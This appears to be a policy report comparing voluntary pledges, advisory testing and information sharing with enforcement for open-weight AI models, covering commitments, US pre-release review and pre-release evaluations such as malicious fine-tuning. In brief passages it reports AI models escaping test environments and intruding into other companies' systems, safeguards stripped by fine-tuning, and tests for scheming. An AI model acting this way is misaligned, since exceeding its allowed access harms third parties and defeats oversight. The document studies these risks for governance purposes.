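# Informal governance of open-source AI: agreements, advice and information sharing compared with enforcement

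## What open-weight release is, and what counts as informal governance

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some of the most capable language models are now released this way, mostly by Chinese companies, and they trail the best commercial services by months. Few laws deal directly with such releases. Most attempts to manage their risks have been informal. Developers make promises, outsiders test models and give advice, and both share results and warnings. What these methods can achieve depends first on what a developer gives away when it publishes a model.

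### Weights, downloads and the word "open"

A stored language model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, describes weights as the parameters that fix how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Computing the weights takes a long and expensive training run, but copying them costs almost nothing.

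A company that keeps its weights private sells access to a model hosted on servers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. Users of an open-weight model have the weights themselves. They can run the model on their own machines without telling anyone, study its internals and pass on copies. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples to change how the model behaves. Anyone who alters a downloaded model and uses or republishes it is a downstream modifier. Developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models.

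The freedom is uneven in practice, because the largest models need specialised hardware. Another Chinese report on Hugging Face's figures, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, put models with under a billion parameters at 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion at 1%, counting only models of known size. Most downloads are therefore not of models near the frontier. This is only mildly reassuring, because a capable group could download a large model once and run it on rented servers.

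Few of these models are open-source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not release data they have no right to share, but they must describe it fully. Even so, Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the required description of the data. Everyday usage is looser, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights.

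A person who has only the weights can change the model but cannot check how the developer made it, such as whether the developer really removed dangerous material from the training data.

### No recall, and safeguards that come off

Open-weight models are hard to govern partly because nobody can recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month when the paper was written. If outsiders had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have taken down its own copy and published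 a better model, but copies that others had already downloaded would have kept working.

The second is that safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, either stay on the developer's servers or can be removed by users. Monitoring and account bans work only while the developer controls access. Filters that screen questions and answers can ship with the weights, but the user can switch them off. Training, above all training the model to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. Sometimes a user does this by accident when training the model on harmless data, but more often it is deliberate. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual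 abuse material.

No research will make a release reversible, because the weights can be copied, but research can make safeguards harder to remove, and some experiments have done so. If a developer filters a whole scientific field out of the training data, the model never learns the material, and anyone who modifies it later has to teach it from scratch. Several teams have considerably reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way, although one attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering laborious.

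Open-weight release affects governance mostly by changing its timing. The developer of a hosted model can watch what happens after release and correct mistakes, but the developer of an open-weight model has nearly all its influence before publication. The same is true of anyone hoping to influence the developer.

### What openness is good for

Two arguments for publishing weights are that open-weight models can cost less to use and that customers don't depend on one supplier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a cost comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, at advertised prices. When DeepSeek raised its list prices in August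 2026, as Mozilla recorded, its users could run the same model themselves or find someone else to host it, which customers of a closed service cannot do.

Open weights help protect privacy because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines and send nothing to the developer. They also help safety research, some of which requires looking inside the model. Scientists outside the leading laboratories can do that only when the weights are published. UK AISI's Model Transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work.

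The best-documented defensive use dates from July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, points out that the lesson that defenders need open models is convenient for a firm whose whole business is hosting them, but hard to dismiss. Commercial providers could vet defenders and lift the filters for them, though this would help the next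 victim only if the vetting came before the attack.

GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open-weight model at hacking that UK AISI had tested by July. Users can run it without going through a provider, which made it useful to Hugging Face but also makes it dangerous in other hands.

Irreversible release also benefits users, who can build on a downloaded model knowing that its developer cannot alter or withdraw it. The practical value of this became apparent in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all customers worldwide.

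### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

At the end of 2026 the leading publishers of open weights are Chinese. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Alibaba makes Qwen, Z.ai makes GLM, and DeepSeek makes the DeepSeek models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August, more than those of any other country, according to Hugging Face figures in Stan's report. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes China's developers as a mix of start-ups and technology giants with different commercial strategies, and says government support has been substantial but may not last.

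Among American companies, Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released the 952-billion-parameter Inkling earlier that year, and the chip maker Nvidia publishes a family of models called Nemotron. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama models, but according to 华尔街见闻, most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Europe's best-known open-weight developer is Mistral, in France. Non-profit and public groups publish less powerful models but tend to publish more about them. A Swiss public consortium, for example, has released weights, data and training code together. Any agreement on open weights that leaves out the Chinese laboratories therefore leaves out most of the frontier, as does any American or European law that cannot reach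 them.

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards. The gap also affects marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. UK AISI's July estimate of the gap in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

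UK AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to problems for specialists with over ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. The main range has 32 steps across some 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier,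 so its real lag on this test was longer than the headline range of months suggests.

AISI treats the range results as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also lack the active defenders that a well-protected real network would have. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the results probably understate those models' ability slightly. Safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few tasks, and the testers got past this by asking again. The largest uncertainty is whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Those jumps were among the biggest AISI had ever recorded, and it warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match them. If the old lag had held, equivalent open models would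 have arrived between August and November.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate for general ability, applying a similar method to a broad index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. A broad index cannot show how well either model hacks. Both methods also count from public release, so they miss models that the closed laboratories have built but not yet released.

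### Three informal tools

Informal governance means trying to influence what developers do without imposing legal duties or penalties. Formal enforcement relies on legal duties backed by penalties, licences, bans or liability. The main informal tools are agreements, advice and information sharing, which differ in what participants contribute, what they receive and who can refuse.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who can say no |
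|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A developer's public promise about testing, safeguards or release | A standard that outsiders can hold the developer to | The developer, by not signing or by breaking its word |
| Advisory relationship | Access to a model before or during release, often with the developer's own test results | Findings and a recommendation | The developer, by releasing anyway; the adviser can decline the work but cannot block the release |
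| Information sharing | Test results, warnings and reports of incidents | Knowledge that other developers, defenders and governments can act on | Whoever holds the information, by keeping it; whoever receives it, by doing nothing |

Under formal enforcement a further party, a regulator or a court, can say no to the developer and make it stick.

Real arrangements lie on a scale between the two. A private conversation in which an official asks a developer to wait a month is at the informal end. A company's own published safety policy is slightly more formal but still weak. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 with no public assessment against its own framework. Joint pledges and standing agreements with government testers are firmer, since more people will notice a breach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more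 formal still. Developers may choose whether to sign it, but it exists to help them comply with a law that binds them either way. Statutes are at the formal end. What happens to a developer that refuses is a better guide to a document's place on this scale than its title.

One American scheme is hard to classify by that measure. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directing agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for government review of the most capable models before release. The order states explicitly that it does not create mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for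 everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. In the meantime OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it broadly only after officials agreed.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Neither can show how OpenAI made its decision, and a company might well grant such a request out of ordinary prudence. But the *Wall Street Journal* reports that industry executives say bypassing the review would be risky (Ramkumar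 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*), which is fairly direct evidence that fear plays a part.

The scheme is not formal enforcement either, because the government has not published the framework and developers have no public rule to obey or challenge. The legal basis for the threat is also doubtful. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers it unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model on American servers, and one of Anthropic's customers has sued over the order. The scheme is probably best described as coercion without rules. Companies' participation under this threat is weak evidence of whether developers would submit to review if nobody could punish them, so it should not count as a success for voluntary governance.

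This case largely does not apply to open-weight developers. The framework exempts American open models, and the June order worked only because Anthropic still ran the servers and could turn the models off. The same order would have achieved nothing against weights already on other people's machines, so a government would have to put similar pressure on an open-weight developer before publication.

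## Pledges and agreements: who signs, what they promise and what they do

A pledge usually begins when a government wants developers to do something but has no law requiring it. Officials draft a text, often with the companies they hope will sign it, and decide whom to invite. The companies then agree to the text, and they and the government announce it. Few pledges since 2023 specify who will check whether the companies keep their promises, or what happens if they don't. Any developer can promise to test a model before release, but developers of open-weight models may be unable to keep a promise to monitor a model or switch it off afterwards, because they may no longer control it.

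### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that officials wrote the terms in consultation with technology leaders and that the companies may already have been following most of them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House fact sheet on the September signers, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presents the pledge as a stopgap that companies could act on at once while officials worked on regulation.

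Of these companies, Meta was the most prominent open-weight developer at the time, and Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI have also published model weights. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed.

The White House's three-page *Voluntary AI Commitments* sets out what signers promised to do. Their own staff and outside experts would attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. Signers would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each major new model, study risks to society, and support AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

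Red-teaming and the public report suit a downloadable model because both come before or at release. But signers did not promise to have red-teamers fine-tune the model first, as a malicious user would, and they did not say what result would stop a release. The other practical promises suit such a model less well. Someone who finds a flaw in a published model can claim a reward, but the developer can correct only its own copy. A user who runs an image model at home can often disable the watermark. The security promise covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it guards against theft and no longer applies once the company publishes them.

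The pledge's scope also leaves out most open-weight models. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Ee and O'Brien considered it notable that the July text explicitly targeted frontier models. Where that text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any yet released, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models they had to surpass. Open-weight models trail the frontier, so hardly any would have qualified. The September version covers models more powerful than the company's own best. It therefore includes each new flagship from a company that publishes its strongest models, but no open-weight model from a company that sells its best models as a service and publishes weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was less capable than models OpenAI already sold, falls outside both versions.

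Nobody had the job of checking whether signers kept their word, and a breach carried no penalty.

### What the signers did

Academic researchers eventually did some of the checking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signers on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text and scored yes or no. The commitment on protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

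The mean score was 52.3%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 42.5%. (The individual scores in the paper give the first group an average nearer 71%, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.) The later signers had less time, though both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better match for the first group's existing business practices. This is plausible, since the government had consulted technology leaders on the terms.

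Signers did worst on protecting weights, with a mean score of 16.7%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI, the open-weight developers named above. No company met all three indicators, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. A developer that plans to publish its weights still needs to protect them until it has finished testing, because if they are stolen earlier it can no longer hold the model back. A low score is easier to excuse in companies that hardly develop models at all, and Wang and colleagues say that the commitment made little sense for them.

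Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, but the 92.2% average is inflated because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. The seven that did make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Meta maintained that it had met its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication.

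These scores measure what companies chose to disclose, so a company with a low score may still have good practices. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Companies also have sound reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and they may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even where the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

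A yes-or-no indicator also cannot show whether red-teaming was competent or whether its findings ever delayed a release. The study does not show that the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Part of the 52.3% may reflect things the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers of future pledges publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they did for each commitment and whether it was new.

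### Seoul and the Chinese commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to a rule about release. Signers agreed to decide in advance which severe risks would be intolerable, set thresholds for them and publish both in a safety framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

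The signers were also more varied. Wang and colleagues list, among others, Meta, Cohere, IBM, Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, which publishes the Falcon models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the 16.

The promise not to deploy suits a downloadable model better than anything in the 2023 text, because the developer has to act on it before release. Its effect depends largely on what the developer counts as a safeguard. A model might stay below a threshold only because it declines harmful requests, and users can remove that behaviour by fine-tuning. An open-weight developer that took the promise seriously would have to judge the model without its safeguards. The commitments leave this judgement to the company, which also sets its own thresholds.

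Follow-through has been uneven. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine published policies. Eight of the nine belong to original Seoul signers, half of that group. The nine include Meta's policy but none from Mistral, Z.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute. Cohere's policy emphasises risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. Meta's 2025 releases showed that a company can publish a framework without using it in public.

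In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed Chinese industry body, published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed. The signers included Zhipu and two leading open-weight developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The pledge resembles the American commitments of 2023, with promises on safety teams, red-teaming, data security, infrastructure security, transparency and research. Of these, red-teaming before release again suits open weights best. It is harder to tell whether the signers acted on their promises, because Wang and colleagues scored no Chinese company.

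### The accord of September 2026

The main American pledge now in force mostly covers how companies supervise themselves. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceX in later reports).

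*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control set out in the two-page document. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and should stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent auditor. Finally, a committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

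The outside audit, which had no equivalent in the 2023 pledge, partly answers the complaint that nobody checks. But the auditor reports to the company's board, so the public may learn little from it. There is no penalty for a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

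Outside reactions were divided. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks.

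The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and on 3 December it agreed a timetable with the six companies. Each must set up its internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reports that a roadmap of technical controls, covering fields including cybersecurity and biosecurity, is due by the same date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

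The companies must hire their auditors a month before they agree on the minimum standards to audit against, which is slightly odd. Still, dated promises are easier to check than the vague ones of 2023. By early January it should be clear whether six named companies have each hired an auditor.

The accord does little to govern open-weight models. Of the signers, Nvidia publishes models regularly, Meta was planning in August to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2, and OpenAI and Google have each published some models while selling stronger ones. Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The promises on training and internal checks apply to any model, but the promises to monitor models in use and to fix what the auditors find do not extend to downloaded copies. A company could repair its own copy and honestly report the problem solved while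 the faulty version kept running elsewhere.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, France gathered a different group. Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration based on the idea that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. The Élysée published the full text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, and Canada and the Netherlands also published it on official sites. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

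Signers promised ways to shut models down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement.

Mistral's signature matters most because the company had signed neither American pledge. Outside testing and shared warnings work reasonably well for its models, but a shutdown mechanism cannot stop downloaded copies of them, or of any weights OpenAI or Microsoft has published. The shutdown promise could still matter if a developer took it as a reason to host its riskiest models and keep their weights private, but that would be a much larger concession than anyone has said they were making.

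### How the American review left out open weights

Government review before release is in principle better suited to open-weight models than most of these promises, because the developer can still decide not to release the model. But the American version of this review does not cover open-weight models.

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the executive order of June 2026 was already a retreat from a draft with a much longer review period. Officials spent July negotiating benchmarks, timelines and rules on who would get access to new models. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House and accepted a framework that the government does not plan to publish.

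Outsiders know its contents only from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, although officials have not clearly defined the last two conditions. Developers can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the administration then examine it in a secure environment, where even the company's staff may have limited access.

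Accounts differ on which open-weight models the review excludes. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for those from American companies. Nolan's sources suggest that the review excludes open-weight models in general, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worry Washington most. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because no text has been published. The difference may matter little for Chinese models, because a voluntary review depends on the developer handing over its model.

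The exclusion followed an energetic campaign for open weights. In late July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained its Kimi K3 model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports that the treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions the same week. On 24 July, 32 companies and industry organisations responded with a joint statement supporting open weights. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI among them, although The Next Web's title puts OpenAI on the other side. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, when Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 25 companies to promote open models for defence, as Axios' *Big Tech lines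 up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported. The White House presented its framework eight days later.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exclusion stemmed partly from this campaign, which he says Nvidia led with a new group, the Little Tech Association. The timing supports a link, but the government has not explained its decision. He also argues that the campaign went too far, because it set out to prevent a threatened crackdown on Chinese models and ended with an exemption from safety review. The joint statement, as Xinhua reports it, opposed bans and premature restrictions, which is different from opposing voluntary tests. Commercial interest was certainly involved. The Next Web points out that Nvidia sells chips to everyone, and that Meta and Hugging Face gain if open models spread.

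The signers argued for leaving open models alone mainly by citing the benefits of openness. They said that more people can examine an open model and repair its faults, that attackers already use advanced AI, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. None of this shows why a month of government testing would do harm. The cost of compliance is a more direct argument, because lighter obligations help smaller companies trying to catch up.

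Another common argument is that a review would be pointless because users can strip an open model's safeguards in minutes, so criminals won't use the version that officials approve. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation. This is not his best point, because a company that hosts its model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account. A better answer is that reviewers can measure what a model is able to do, and that measurement is still useful if users remove the safeguards. Reviewers could also remove the safeguards themselves before testing the model.

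MacCarthy is more persuasive when he compares two versions of one product. During a security test, a contractor's mistake let Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model, onto the internet, and it altered another company's systems. He sees no reason to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 from the same scrutiny just because Meta plans to publish its weights. He also cites security researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. In his most alarming example, a researcher asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This example is weaker because MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

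The lag between open and closed models partly supports the exemption, a point MacCarthy does not discuss. If open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, officials will often have already reviewed a closed model of similar ability, and a second review would teach them less. But the closed model was released with monitoring and account bans. Reviewing the open model would help officials judge what happens when the same ability is available without these safeguards, and would give defenders some warning.

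If the review is truly voluntary, the developer can still publish a model that fails it. MacCarthy would therefore back reviews with a ban on models that fail, enforced through hosting sites and cloud companies within reach of American law. He would also make compliance a condition of access to the American market for every model, partly to give the US government leverage in safety talks with China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would instead make it a national priority to develop safer American open-weight models, so that users have an alternative to the Chinese ones.

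It is unclear whether the exemption benefits the exempt companies. Some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others do not know whether they could voluntarily submit an open-weight model for review.

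## Outside advice and testing before a release

The American government's review does not cover open-weight models, so a developer that wants a second opinion before publishing one has to seek it out. Outsiders sometimes give advice uninvited. In 2019, they persuaded a student in Munich not to publish a language model, which is still the clearest case of outside advice changing a release.

### The copies of GPT-2

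In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and published only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce spam and fake news. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, set out to reproduce the largest version using computing time that Google gave researchers for free. In June he announced that he had succeeded and would publish the weights on 1 July.

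That left a few weeks for people to argue with him, and staff at OpenAI did, as did Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Leahy explained in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that an argument about precedent had changed his mind. The argument was that somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and by then developers would need an established habit of waiting and consulting others. Publishing a copy of GPT-2 against OpenAI's wishes would help to establish the opposite habit, even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless. Leahy also found that his copy was considerably weaker than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it than he had first thought.

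The advice led Leahy to withhold his copy, but this delayed a public copy of the largest version by only about seven weeks. On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and argued that many others could do the same. OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

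Persuading one developer not to release a model keeps it out of circulation only if every other developer able to build it also holds back. Far fewer groups can afford to reproduce a frontier model today than could copy GPT-2, which should make agreement easier. But most of them are companies competing for the same users, and an argument about precedent may persuade them less than it persuaded a student.

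### How a review works

A modern review starts when the developer gives outsiders access to a nearly finished model. They may only be able to send it questions over the internet, they may also be able to fine-tune it on the developer's servers, or they may hold the weights themselves. Deeper access lets them find more if they also have enough time and know something about how the developer trained the model.

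The testers then assess what a malicious user could do with the model. Testing the product that customers will use makes sense for a hosted model, but it is only a starting point for an open-weight model. Testers can switch off the filters on the developer's servers, then fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. They can also train it to be better at a harmful task, as a well-resourced attacker might. Each of these steps takes more resources than the last and comes closer to the worst case.

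Outside testers report what they found, usually by comparing the model with others already available, and may recommend changes or a delay. The developer then decides whether to publish the model, retrain it, wait, or offer it only as a hosted service.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI used the most demanding kind of test before it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues called the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text.

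Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "high" risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI also asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and they could question the researchers. According to the model card that OpenAI published with the model, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting laboratory protocols and replaced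 an outdated virology test.

Few developers have given such an exact account of what they did with advice. The account shows that the reviewers improved the tests, but not that they influenced whether or when OpenAI released the model. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July, saying the company needed time for more safety tests, but he presented this as OpenAI's own decision. The reviewers examined a method and did not test the model themselves, so they depended on OpenAI to run the experiments well.

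### Inkling and staged access

Thinking Machines Lab used outside testers before it released Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* names four organisations that had early access. Scale AI looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules on misuse. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

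Thinking Machines also ran its own tests. One set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. In another, staff fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The altered models gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to open-weight models that people could already download. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed.

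In its loosely worded summary of the outside results, the company says that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, "where relevant", that they did not find Inkling's safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. The second finding is much less reassuring, because other models' safeguards may be poor, and the summary doesn't make clear which finding applies to which area of testing. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because the fine-tuning experiment directly addresses the main worry about weapons and hacking, and Inkling was not at the frontier.

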